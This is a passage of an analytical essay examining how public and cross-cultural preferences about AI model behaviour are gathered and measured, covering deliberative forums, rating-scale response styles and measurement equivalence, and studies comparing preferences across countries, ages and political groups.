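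Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the 19 proposals that participants discussed. Participants preferred that users make an active choice about memory, rather than have the agent remember things by default or ask only once. They wanted an agent to ask clarifying questions before producing anything and to tell users when it was picking up on emotional cues. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, they also preferred agents tailored to a culture or region over standardised ones.

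This forum is valuable because it reached countries that barely appear in PRISM. But the samples were small, averaging under 180 people per country, and Meta's description of them as representative is too strong. The Stanford summary also calls them representative, but its discussion of the data claims this only for gender. Participants spoke English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which would exclude many people in India, Nigeria and South Africa. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* appears to describe the Indian part of the forum. Of 570 people in the discussion and control groups, 271 completed the final survey.

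In November 2025, Stanford ran a third forum with a wider group of companies: Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. It had 503 participants from the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants supported using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before acting. For example, they might accept an agent that prepares a bank transfer but waits for the user to confirm it.

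In Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in both countries preferred culturally tailored agents, but they wanted the agent to ask users about their norms instead of inferring them from location or language. If that preference is widespread, it is an argument against giving everyone in India an "Indian" model, however good its data. An agent that asks about norms would not assume that an Indian user seeking advice on a wedding or a family dispute shares the majority's customs.

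Neither summary gives separate percentages for Americans and Indians, mentions any disagreement between them, or refers to a control group. The summaries also don't name any product or policy that a company changed as a result of the forum. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the views expressed underscored the importance of areas Cohere already focused on. Alice Siu, the Stanford lab's associate director, said more companies would join another forum in 2026.

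### Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input to AI, covers far more countries, but its discussions are much shorter. Its Global Dialogues recruit people through Prolific, as PRISM did, and bring them together on Remesh, the platform used in Community Alignment's pilot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* describes sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. Some questions recur in every round to track changes over time. Others cover specific scenarios or come from partners such as AI companies, governments and civil society groups.

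The project ran seven rounds in 2025 with more than 6,000 people across 70 countries. An even spread would be roughly 90 people per country over the year, or about 12 per round, which is too few for reliable national results from a single round. The project describes its participants as a representative sample of the globe, but recruiting through an online panel isn't enough to establish that.

Most of the results in the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* concern how people use AI and how much they trust it. The results on companionship come closer to showing how people want models to behave. Of the participants, 73% supported actively discouraging children's emotional attachment to AI. While 54% found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, only 17% found AI romantic partners acceptable.

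In the 2023 forum, about 37% of participants in each country would have allowed informed users to have romantic relationships with chatbots. The two studies differed in their countries, dates and methods, so the gap between their results supports only weak conclusions. People can dislike something and still think adults should be free to choose it, as with OpenAI's prompts about erotica, so the 17% is not evidence of support for a ban.

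These percentages also don't show what a model should write. A model could discourage a lonely child's attachment by suggesting the child talk to a parent, by ending the conversation or by sounding less affectionate. Global Dialogues could include questions about such answers, since its format includes scenarios about how models should respond.

The project also ran a round on AI agents in connection with the industry-wide forum. The Collective Intelligence Project announced it in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, which raised questions such as how much leeway an agent should have and how to balance convenience against privacy and oversight. Asking both groups the same questions could show whether people reach the same views in a few minutes on Remesh as they do at a longer event with briefings and experts. If they do, the cheaper method would be a sensible way to reach more countries.

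### A constitution from one country

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI asked the public for principles instead of reactions to proposals. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 Americans to draft a constitution, a list of written principles for a model. A developer can use such principles in training more directly than a forum's percentages, but the exercise provides no evidence on whether people in India or Brazil would have written the same ones.

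### How much weight considered opinions deserve

The main argument for discussion is that many people have no settled view on how a chatbot should behave, a complaint Ghafouri and colleagues made about ordinary preference data. The 2023 forum gives some evidence that discussion helps. Before the forum, 14% of German participants had no opinion on whether chatbots meant for information should favour consistent replies over edgy ones. Afterwards, 3% had no opinion, and support for consistency had risen from 63% to 75%. The control group's average rating moved slightly in the opposite direction.

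Even after the event, many participants did not understand one of the best-known faults of chatbots, which is that they hallucinate, or produce false or nonsensical output. Among German participants, 60% correctly identified what the term means, as did about half in the United States, 46% in Spain and 33% in Brazil. All four figures were higher than before the event. This lack of understanding matters more for a proposal about medical advice than for one about telling people they are talking to a bot.

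A more basic objection is that the wider public has not attended the forum. Once participants have read the briefings and questioned experts, their opinions no longer show what their neighbours think. The organisers accept this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* says the aim is to learn what an informed public would want from AI. That aim is reasonable, provided the participants resemble the wider public before the discussion begins.

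Chang and colleagues support that claim by comparing participants with the control group, but both groups came from the third of the original sample who had expressed interest in the event, so the comparison can't show whether they resembled the other two-thirds. About 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar, which seems high for October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Support for letting people use chatbots as they liked, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among American chatbot users than among non-users. If only 30% of Americans had used one, correcting the sample for this would lower support by six to nine points. The organisers could check for such differences by comparing the interested third with everyone else who took the first survey.

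Sponsors also strongly influence the agenda. Malkin and Alnemr, in *Big Tech Driven Deliberative Projects*, examine the context in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned work of this kind. In the 2023 forum, participants could write questions for the experts but rated proposals that others had written. Someone who thought a chatbot should not act as a companion at all had no proposal for that view, only one that would limit the chatbot to friendship.

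The organisers reply that outsiders check the materials. In 2025, the reviewers included academics in India and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group. Outside review is a good safeguard against slanted briefings, but it can't add questions that a company never asked. The evidence of slant in 2023 is mixed. Opinions of AI's impact improved by four to nine points among participants in every country after the forum, but participants in Spain and the United States also became much more likely to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. The comparison with the control group covers only the proposals, so either change might have occurred without the forum.

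The forums include few countries partly because of cost, since each country needs hundreds of participants and discussions in a suitable language. Meta responded to criticism of the small number by adding five countries in 2024, but the industry-wide forum went back to two. The first two forums covered nine countries, far fewer than Global Dialogues, but most of the nine had a couple of hundred participants or more, so the forums provide better evidence about each country.

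Participants' strongest reason to complain is that they can learn little about the results' influence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab acknowledged this when it announced the 2024 results in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. It said that Meta would publish more about its use of the findings and fund independent researchers to evaluate the data, and that the lab would hold calls with past participants to explain what had happened to their input.

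According to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, the forum informed the company's strategy on what chatbots can remember and guided features such as notices telling users about AI activity. The clearest example of a forum's effect on Meta's general page about the forums is older and unrelated to language models. After a 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds, Meta added mute assist, a tool that uses automatic speech detection.

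Meta may have introduced notices and memory controls even without the forum, since they are common features that also serve its interests. More than 70% of participants in each of the four countries wanted chatbots to keep to friendly companionship. Acting on that preference could lose Meta users, so a public account of what it did in response would be much stronger evidence that the forum influenced the company.

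## When a rating means the same thing in two countries

After Meta's 2023 forum, support for letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise replies was 33 points higher in Brazil than in Germany. Researchers have repeatedly found that people in Latin America agree with survey statements more readily than people in northern Europe, whatever the statements are about. This tendency to agree could explain some of the gap, but probably only a small part, because Brazilian support averaged only about 3 points above German support on six other proposals from the same forum.

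Most ratings of model answers can't be checked so easily. A scale has measurement equivalence across countries if people who hold the same view give the same ratings on average, wherever they live. Without it, a country's average may be higher only because its people give high scores more freely.

### Two people with the same tastes

Suppose a rater's score for an answer follows the equation

r = a + b·u + error

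where u is how much the person likes the answer, and a and b describe how they use the scale. Someone with a high a is generous to everything, and someone with a high b spreads their scores widely. These habits are response styles, meaning they are independent of the thing rated. In the invented example below, Ana and Ben like each answer equally, and the error is zero.

| Answer | Liking (u) | Ana's score (a = 30, b = 10) | Ben's score (a = 60, b = 5) |
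|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 | 65 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 70 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 75 |
| D | 4 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 2.5 | 55 | 72.5 |

Ben's average is 17.5 points higher for no reason except his use of the scale. Subtracting each person's own average removes a but not b, since

r − average r = b · (u − average u) + remaining error

Ana's scores become −15, −5, 5 and 15, while Ben's become −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. Ranking the answers by each person's scores removes both habits and gives the order D, C, B, A for both people, because a positive b never changes the order. With real raters, the error can change the order, and does so more often for someone like Ben, whose scores are close together.

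Both methods also remove information about how much a person liked the answers on average. If Ben really liked all four answers more than Ana did, neither his ranking nor his adjusted scores would show it. We can therefore use rankings to learn which answers people in Mexico and Britain prefer, but not which country's people like the answers more overall.

PRISM's model rankings used the order of ratings but still depended partly on b, because a gap of more than five points counted as a win and a smaller gap as a tie. Ana's preference for B over A would count as a win, while Ben's identical preference would count as a tie.

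### Structure, units and zero point

Researchers usually test equivalence with several questions that measure one thing, such as trust in scientists. They estimate a and b for each question in each country, then check how much worse their model fits the data when they force these values to be equal. The usual levels build on one another:

| Level | What must match between countries | What researchers can then compare |
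|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions belong together | Whether people treat the questions as being about the same things |
| Same units (metric) | Structure and b | Differences within each country, and how closely opinions go with traits such as age |
| Same zero point (scalar) | Structure, b and a | Country averages |

Temperature scales illustrate the last two. Celsius and Kelvin have the same units but different zero points, so a ten-degree rise is the same on both, but a room at 20 on the Celsius scale is at 293 on the Kelvin scale. *Cross-Cultural Differences in Students' Intention to Use RSS Feeds* (2015) explains that, for survey answers, having the same units means that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" represents the same change in opinion in each group.

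Equivalence often fails at the zero point. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) compared workers from several countries and could not establish equal zero points for every question. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, the result depended on how the researchers grouped the questions. When they treated support for all military uses as one attitude, forcing the zero points to match across countries reduced a standard index of fit by 0.015, more than the usual limit of 0.010. The drop was 0.009 when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses.

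Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The structure and units of the ratings matched, but the zero points did not. After a statistical correction, 62 of the 68 changed rank. This overstates the correction's effect, because it worked for only two of the four aspects of trust, so the new ranking also left out half of the questions. Dropping those questions without any correction also changed the rank of 62 places. When Yang and Ma compared corrected and uncorrected scores on the same questions, 36 places changed rank, usually by one position, though one moved by 11. On this evidence, it is fairly safe to divide countries broadly into high-trust and low-trust groups, but not to rank countries with similar scores.

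Scholars disagree about how much equivalence matters. Inglehart and Welzel, whose map Community Alignment used, argued in a paper with two colleagues that concern about it is overstated. Others replied that a lack of equivalence can distort averages and correlations in ways that are hard to tell apart from real differences. Ratings can also pass the test for equivalence and still not be comparable. If people in one country add ten points to every answer, the data look exactly as they would if those people held a more favourable opinion.

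### Evidence on response styles

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises a study of 26 countries in which people in southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed with statements more often than people in northern and western Europe. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favoured the midpoint and avoided the ends of the scale, while those in Malaysia and India did nearly the opposite.

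In *Rating versus ranking*, Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009) studied business students in 16 countries who rated how important different features of a job were. Their statistics imply that country accounted for roughly 9% of the variation between students in how often they chose the midpoint, and about 23% in how often they gave low ratings. These figures are approximate because they depend on the assumption that slightly more than half of the 1,965 students answered in their native language. They also overstate how much response styles differ between countries, since students in one country may really care less about job security than students in another.

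A better way to isolate a habit of agreeing is to use pairs of statements with opposite meanings, since someone who agrees with both isn't expressing a consistent view. According to a review by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005) analysed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, and had such pairs for ten of the countries. The review also reports that different surveys' estimates of how much people in each country tend to agree correlated at 0.5 to 0.7, although the surveys used different questions and samples. One survey's estimates therefore account for between a quarter and a half of the variation in another's. This is good evidence of a lasting habit, though the particular questions could also explain much of the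 variation.

The causes are less clear. Harzing's 26-country study found more agreement in cultures that accept hierarchy and dislike uncertainty, while Johnson and colleagues found the reverse on both counts. Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that national differences in style also varied with the type of question. Applying a correction for Japan from an agree-disagree survey to slider ratings would therefore be a mistake.

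Correcting for response style can change a conclusion. One study of 45 countries reported that people's experiences of love became more intense as countries developed, then less intense beyond a certain point. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, reanalysed the data, allowing for people's tendency to choose extreme answers. The standardised measure of the curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14 and its range of plausible values now included zero, so the curve might still exist, but the evidence for it was weak.

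The equation's straight line may be too simple. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, analysed 0-to-4 ratings of how harmful AI-generated images were. East Asian and Latinx raters separated images that trained experts considered safe from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. But their higher scores corresponded less closely to the experts' judgements, and for East Asian raters the match did not consistently improve between scores of 1 and 3. No single pair of values for a and b would correct that. It is unclear whether these raters used the middle of the scale differently or disagreed with the experts about moderate harm. When Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' judgements as the standard instead of the experts', Black raters matched it least.

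### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | Information it keeps | Habits that can distort it | Information it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnumbered slider, as in PRISM | Order and size of the gaps | a and b | None by design, but gaps may not be comparable between people |
| Choice among four, as in Community Alignment | The favourite | Neither a nor b | Order of the other three, and strength of preference |
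| Full ranking of four, as in OpenAI's 2025 study | Order of all six pairs | Neither a nor b | Strength of preference, and whether any answer is good |
| Weight from −10 to 10, as in CoVal | Direction and importance | a and b | None by design, but a 10 may not mean the same to everyone |

A finer scale helps with some rating habits. When Harzing and colleagues used seven points instead of five, with a different group of students, midpoint answers fell from 21% to 13% and answers at the ends from 28% to 23%. Countries also differed less in both habits. But the surplus of high ratings over low ones barely changed, at 57 to 58 percentage points. PRISM's slider has 100 positions, which might reduce clustering at the ends, but there is little reason to expect it to make generous raters less generous.

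Harzing and colleagues also tested ranking. Students read short workplace scenarios and ranked the best three of seven responses. In these rankings, the United States was closest to Ireland and Canada, whereas on ratings of job features it had been closest to Malaysia, Greece and Thailand. The researchers take this as a sign that rankings reveal culture, while ratings reveal response style. They acknowledge that the two formats covered different topics, which could explain some of the change. It is also hard for researchers to discover that their expectations are wrong if they judge a method by whether it groups countries as expected.

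The loss of intensity matters most when a minority cares a great deal. Suppose 90% of raters slightly prefer answer A to B, and 10% find A deeply offensive. A reward model fitted to their choices will score A higher by log 9, or about 2.2. The gap would be the same if the 90% felt strongly and the 10% barely minded, because it depends only on the share of raters who chose each answer. As a compromise, *Artificial Hivemind* asks whether a preference between two answers is strong or weak. This recovers some intensity, but people may also differ in how readily they call a preference strong.

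CoVal's weights preserve intensity but let b affect the result. If half of the raters give a criterion −10 and the other half, who care just as much but avoid the ends of the scale, give it +5, its mean is −2.5 and an answer loses marks for satisfying it. A country whose people favour extreme numbers would gain unintended influence. Researchers have 30 to 120 weights per person for the ready-made criteria, so they could estimate how widely each person's weights are spread. Dividing by that spread would even out people's influence, but it would also reduce that of people who really do care more.

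### Translation and English-only tasks

Ranking does not correct for a bad translation. If an answer is warm in English but stiff in Hindi, Indian raters may rank it last because of its style, and the result will look like a difference in values. In Community Alignment's five-country survey, translation may have made the model's default answer read less naturally, which could help explain why Indians chose it much less often than Americans did. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning bilingual people to the English or Hindi version and comparing their choices.

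Labels on a scale cause a similar problem. Harzing and colleagues cite a study in which people scored phrases by how positive they were. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" scored 87. Their Japanese equivalents scored 91 and 101, so the Japanese for "good" was rated more positive than the English "very good".

Keeping everything in English, as PRISM mostly did, avoids translation but changes both who takes part and how they judge. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) gave students in 14 countries a questionnaire in English or their native language, assigning the versions as randomly as practical. She considered only questions on which a country's students differed from British ones. The language made a significant difference in 25 of 51 comparisons about cultural values but in 5 of 21 about reasons for choosing a course. She had already standardised each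 person's answers, so a general tendency to give high or low scores does not explain the result.

Answering in English also makes countries look more alike. In the 2009 study, a statistic measuring differences between countries was 46% lower in English than in native languages on the five-point scale and 32% lower on the seven-point scale. It was also 31% lower with ranking, although the reduction was significant for far fewer items. PRISM may therefore understate how much countries differ, and its reliance on fluent English speakers, who are unusual in many countries, may add to this.

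### Ways to check and correct ratings

In back-translation, one person translates a text and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back so that researchers can compare the two. This catches changes in meaning but can miss tone, because a stiff Hindi sentence may return as good English. For their second questionnaire, Harzing and colleagues had bilingual students check whether each sentence sounded natural. This took at least three hours, and up to eight over several sessions for languages such as Japanese. Community Alignment used professional translators for its prepared prompts, but its raters also read answers that a model had just written, which nobody could check in advance.

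Cognitive interviews ask people to explain how they understood a question and reached an answer. The polling company Gallup used them to prepare questions about AI for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup instead listed common uses and named tools familiar in each country. This makes the question easier to understand, but its wording now differs between countries.

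Gallup also dropped a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, because many felt both. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The final version asks separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. This captures mixed feelings better, but unlike the original question, it lets people who tend to say yes do so every time. Gallup plans to examine whether its definition of AI produces comparable answers across countries.

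Such testing seems to be uncommon. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI, and 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage. For preference data, a few interviews in each country could show whether people who call an answer "perfect" mean it is correct, polite or simply good enough.

Anchoring vignettes measure scale habits more directly by having everyone rate the same short descriptions. In *The Effect of Response Style on Self-Reported Conscientiousness Across 20 Countries* (Mõttus, Allik and colleagues, 2012), 2,965 students rated themselves and 30 invented people, who ranged from very careless to very conscientious. Because the invented people were the same everywhere, apart from translation and local names, differences in how often students used the ends of the scale were less likely to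 reflect real differences in character. Correcting for students' use of the ends of the scale changed how countries ranked on self-rated conscientiousness.

The same method could work for preference data. In the example above, if we knew that everyone's liking was 1 for answer A and 4 for answer D, Ana's scores of 40 and 70 would give b = 30/3 = 10 and a = 30. Ben's 65 and 80 would give b = 5 and a = 60. We could then convert their other scores to the same scale. Real ratings contain errors, so researchers would need more than two anchors.

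Answers that everyone likes equally are hard to find. Most people would agree that someone who misses every deadline is not conscientious, but there is no such fact about whether an answer on religion is good. The best anchors would be answers whose quality hardly depends on taste, such as a clear reply to a simple factual question or a recipe given to someone who asked for a science essay. Community Alignment's training tasks included mismatches like the recipe, but its raters chose one answer instead of scoring all four, so the tasks could not show how they used a scale. Adding a few anchors to a collection like PRISM would take each person several minutes and would help researchers tell whether a country's raters score generously or actually like the answers more.

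## How far preferences differ by country, language and demographic group

People who choose between answers, instead of scoring them, can't distort the result by being generous or cautious with a scale. But choices can still differ between two countries because of other factors, such as the raters' ages. Suppose 70% of raters in one country and 40% in another are under 35, and in both countries 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer answer A. Answer A then wins in the first country with 54% and loses in the second with 48%, although each age group's preferences are the same in both countries.

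From here on, a country difference means a gap in preferences that remains when raters in both countries judge the same candidate answers to the same prompt and have the same mix of ages, genders and levels of education. Researchers can control for those traits by recruiting matched samples, weighting the data or using regression. A developer choosing a default for one country's users may still want the unadjusted gap, since a young population is a real feature of a country. The adjusted gap shows whether country helps predict preferences once age, gender and education are known.

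### What a ten-point gap amounts to

Suppose 60% of people in one country and 50% in another of equal size prefer an answer, so that 55% prefer it overall. If we score each choice as 1 or 0, the total variance is 0.55 × 0.45. Each country's figure is 0.05 away from the overall one, so the share of the variance that lies between the countries is

0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45) = 0.0025 / 0.2475 ≈ 1%

The other 99% of the variation is between people in the same country. Some of it reflects lasting differences in taste, and some is the kind of inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues described.

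If country explains only 1% of the variation in people's choices, it is negligible for guessing what one person will choose. That would be the case if 55% of people in one country and 45% in another preferred the same answer to an alternative. Knowing someone's country would then let us guess their choice correctly 55% of the time instead of 50%. But a different answer would win in each country. A reward model fitted to the first country's choices would score the first answer about 0.2 higher than the alternative, one fitted to the second country's would score it about 0.2 lower, and one fitted to both would score the two equally.

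Small differences on many questions can also combine to reveal which country a person is from. If 55% of people in one country and 45% in another would give a particular answer to each of 100 unrelated questions, counting a person's answers would identify their country about 84% of the time. *PLURAL* reports a similar result from real surveys of values, where a simple classifier trained on answers from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe picked the right country for 89% of people, compared with 20% for guessing.

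If 60% of people in one country prefer a response and 50% in another do, researchers need about 390 people from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference on a single prompt. PRISM's regional rankings and most of the international comparisons below are based on much smaller groups. Asking each person about many prompts can partly make up for a small sample, but ten answers from one person provide less information than one answer from each of ten people.

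### Following a custom or one's own wishes

In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) surveyed 200 Prolific members in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about scenes in which a local custom conflicts with a personal wish. For example, a guest at a family dinner in Ukraine can follow the custom by finishing the meal and complimenting the host, or leave some food on the plate to show satisfaction. Each participant judged seven of the 63 scenes, saying what they would personally do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The scenes came from an existing collection of national customs, and GPT-4o wrote the conflicting personal wishes.

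The table shows how often people in each country chose the personal wish over the custom.

| Participants' country | What they would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.1% | 30.0% |
| South Africa | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| India | 23.9% | 18.6% |
| United Kingdom | 23.9% | 21.8% |
| United States | 22.9% | 26.8% |

In every country, most answers followed the custom. How often people chose the personal wish did not fit the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist societies. Brazilians chose it almost twice as often as Americans, although the United States scores 91 on a common index of individualism and Brazil scores 38.

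If the five groups were equally large, country would account for about 3% of the variance on each question. The margin of error for the gaps between countries depends on how similar each person's answers were to one another. Forty people with seven answers each would give 280 answers per country. If these were all independent, the 19-point gap between Brazil and the United States would have a margin of error of about 8 points. If each person always answered the same way, there would in effect be only 40 answers per country, and the margin would be 20 points. The true margin must lie between these two figures.

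These raw figures alone do not show a difference between countries, because participants did not all judge the same scenes. Borah and colleagues set scenes in the participant's own country, a nearby one or a distant one. To separate the influences, they fitted a regression, removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the fit became. In the next table, larger numbers mean the factor explained more.

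| Factor removed | What they would do | What most people would consider appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Country where the scene takes place | 67.4 | 53.5 |
| Participant's country | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Distance between the two countries | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Participant's age and gender | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The participant's country made a statistically significant difference to both answers. The country in the scene explained more of the variation, partly because the scenes covered more countries than the sample did. The scene therefore seems to have shaped people's answers at least as much as where they lived. The tests probably overstate how certain these results are, because Borah and colleagues list no factor for the individual participant. Without one, a regression treats seven answers from one person as if they came from seven people.

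The zeros for age and gender are misleading. Removing a factor from a regression nearly always worsens the fit a little, if only by chance, so an exact zero suggests that another term accounted for the same variation. The regression also had a term combining the participant's age and gender with those of the other person in the scene, which may have stayed in the model when the simpler term was removed. Borah and colleagues conclude that country matters more than age and gender for people as well as for language models, but their figures for people don't support that comparison.

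Participants agreed with one another least about scenes in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in a culture they know well. This is plausible, but they measure agreement as the share of a group that picked the more popular option, which tends to be higher in small groups. Three people drawn from an evenly divided population will show 75% agreement on average, and nine about 64%. The pattern would be more convincing if the groups judging familiar and foreign scenes were the same size.

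This task also differs from preference data collection because participants chose what to do, while raters choose what a model should say. Someone who would finish the meal in Ukraine might still want a chatbot to tell them that leaving a little is an option. The instructions also identified which option followed the local expectation, which may have made participants more likely to choose it.

### Whether people favour answers from their own culture

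A more direct test is to show people answers by compatriots and by foreigners without saying which are which. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, did this with the morals of stories. They took summaries of 14 novels, one for each of 14 pairs of language and country, such as Portuguese and Brazil, and machine-translated each summary into every language. For each story, three Prolific members per language then wrote the lesson they drew from it.

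The morals readers drew from stories varied, but mostly not by country. In response to a Dutch story about a detective, one Arabic reader wrote that anyone can make a mistake however sure they are, and a Czech reader wrote that even an experienced person can make one. A French reader thought some truths were better left unrevealed. Wu and Piper measured how close the morals were in meaning and found an average similarity of 0.42 between two people writing in different languages. The average was only 0.011 higher for two people writing in the same language, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

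Another group of Prolific members then read one of five stories and chose between pairs of morals. Wu and Piper varied whether each moral was written for that story and whether it came from the reader's own language and country. They ran every moral through an extra round of machine translation so that local ones would not read more naturally than the others. The survey produced over 2,100 choices across ten types of comparison. Readers strongly preferred morals written for the story they had read and slightly preferred morals from their own culture.

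That slight preference is hard to distinguish from no preference. Each type of comparison has 210 choices, or 15 per language, which gives a margin of error of about seven points around an even split. Two types varied the culture while keeping the fit to the story equal, and combining them would reduce the margin to about five points. The true margins would be wider if readers who judged several pairs tended to choose the same way each time. Wu and Piper's conclusion that readers reliably favoured morals from their own background is stronger than their results justify.

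The same readers preferred morals written by GPT-4o to human ones in every comparison, including those with morals from their own culture. They may have done so partly because of the writing's polish and partly because the models' morals referred more explicitly to widely shared values such as security and kindness. Whether a person or a model wrote a moral affected their preferences more than which culture it came from. A developer who looked only at people's choices in 14 countries would conclude that they all wanted the same kind of answer.

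Asking what is typical of a country gives a clearer result, but it is a different question. In PLURAL's blind test, 176 Prolific members in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of answers to dilemmas, such as whether to compete with colleagues for a promotion, and said which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country. One answer came from a small Llama model tuned on synthetic preferences, which other models had written from national survey data. The other came from the untuned model or from one tuned on Community Alignment.

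| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untuned model | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| A model tuned on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | not tested |

These figures are estimated chances of picking the model tuned on survey data. The results were significant in India and Japan but not in Brazil. Only 31 Indian, 40 Brazilian and 33 Japanese participants compared this model with the untuned one, and each judged ten pairs. The Brazilian figure of 58% would have been clearly above chance if all 400 answers had been independent, but it was not significant once the researchers accounted for repeated answers by the same people and about the same dilemmas. The same correction could weaken the findings of Borah and colleagues, who had about as many people per country.

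The test does not show whether Indian and Japanese people want different answers. People in each country judged only one tuned model, the one for their own country, so nobody knows whether Indians would have found the Japanese model just as typical of India. They might have, because the tuned models retained only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles. Tuning could have moved all the models in a similar direction, such as towards harmony at work, which people in both countries found more typical of their own country than the untuned model's answers.

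People can also recognise a value as typical of their country without sharing it. One Japanese participant wrote that society there emphasises harmony, but that individual expression mattered more to them personally. The researchers asked which answer matched participants' own values, but reported only the results for the question about the country because they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values. The same problem affects the results they reported. In the Indian group, 53 of 68 participants were men and 52 were under 30, and young men's ideas of what is typically Indian may be no more representative than their own values. The 36 dilemmas were also those on which the models' automated scores differed most, so the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

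### Age, politics and ethnicity within countries

The largest study of demographic differences, HUMAINE, covers only the United Kingdom and the United States. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people compared 28 models. All three researchers work at Prolific, which supplied the participants. Each person chose a topic and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked the better model overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie.

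To separate the influence of different traits, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula. Each model has a general level of skill, θ, and a set of adjustments, u, for the rater's age group, ethnicity and political affiliation. When model i meets model j, its advantage is

η = θᵢ − θⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √3

where each u is the sum of that model's three adjustments for the rater. The chances of a win, a tie and a loss for model i are then in the ratio

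e^η : ν : e^−η

where ν sets how common ties are. If 10% of comparisons between equal models end in a tie, each model wins 45%. An age adjustment that raises η by just 0.1 changes this to about 50% against 41%. Because every comparison helps to estimate all three kinds of adjustment, the formula can credit a pattern to age instead of politics even though every rater has both.

Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, also ranked first in the older groups in both countries.

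Some of these shifts will be noise, as in PRISM. Each of the study's 22 demographic groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per model. A model's share of wins therefore has a margin of error of seven to nine points, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. Petrova and colleagues do not report how far ranks move between random groups of the same size, but the other two traits, politics and ethnicity, offer a rough check. They divide people into more groups than age does, so chance should move their rankings at least as much, yet their rankings moved about half as far. The method complicates this comparison by pulling small differences towards zero, but the importance of age looks real.

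The cause of the difference between age groups is less certain. The two models always received the same messages, so each comparison was fair, but older and younger people may have discussed different things. The formula did not adjust for gender, education or familiarity with chatbots. Older people were also somewhat more likely to call the overall comparison a tie (12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group). The gap was wider for ratings of how well a model performed the task (39% against 32%), but all age groups declared ties about equally often on communication style.

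HUMAINE also has no separate adjustment for country, although it is one of the few studies large enough to estimate one. Among people over 55, Magistral's rank differed by five places between the United States and the United Kingdom, compared with four places between the youngest and oldest Americans. These figures cover one model and have no measure of uncertainty, so they are too weak to support a conclusion. Still, the finding about age does not make country unimportant, because the researchers compared age only with politics and ethnicity when they found that it mattered more.

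The small effect of politics is probably due more to the conversations than to the people. More than 70% of the conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport and cooking. Republicans and Democrats have little reason to disagree about a recipe, for example. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% declared a tie. Demographic groups can differ more when raters judge harm directly, as Mishra and colleagues found when they compared ethnic groups' ratings of AI-generated images.

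### Knowing a culture and speaking its language

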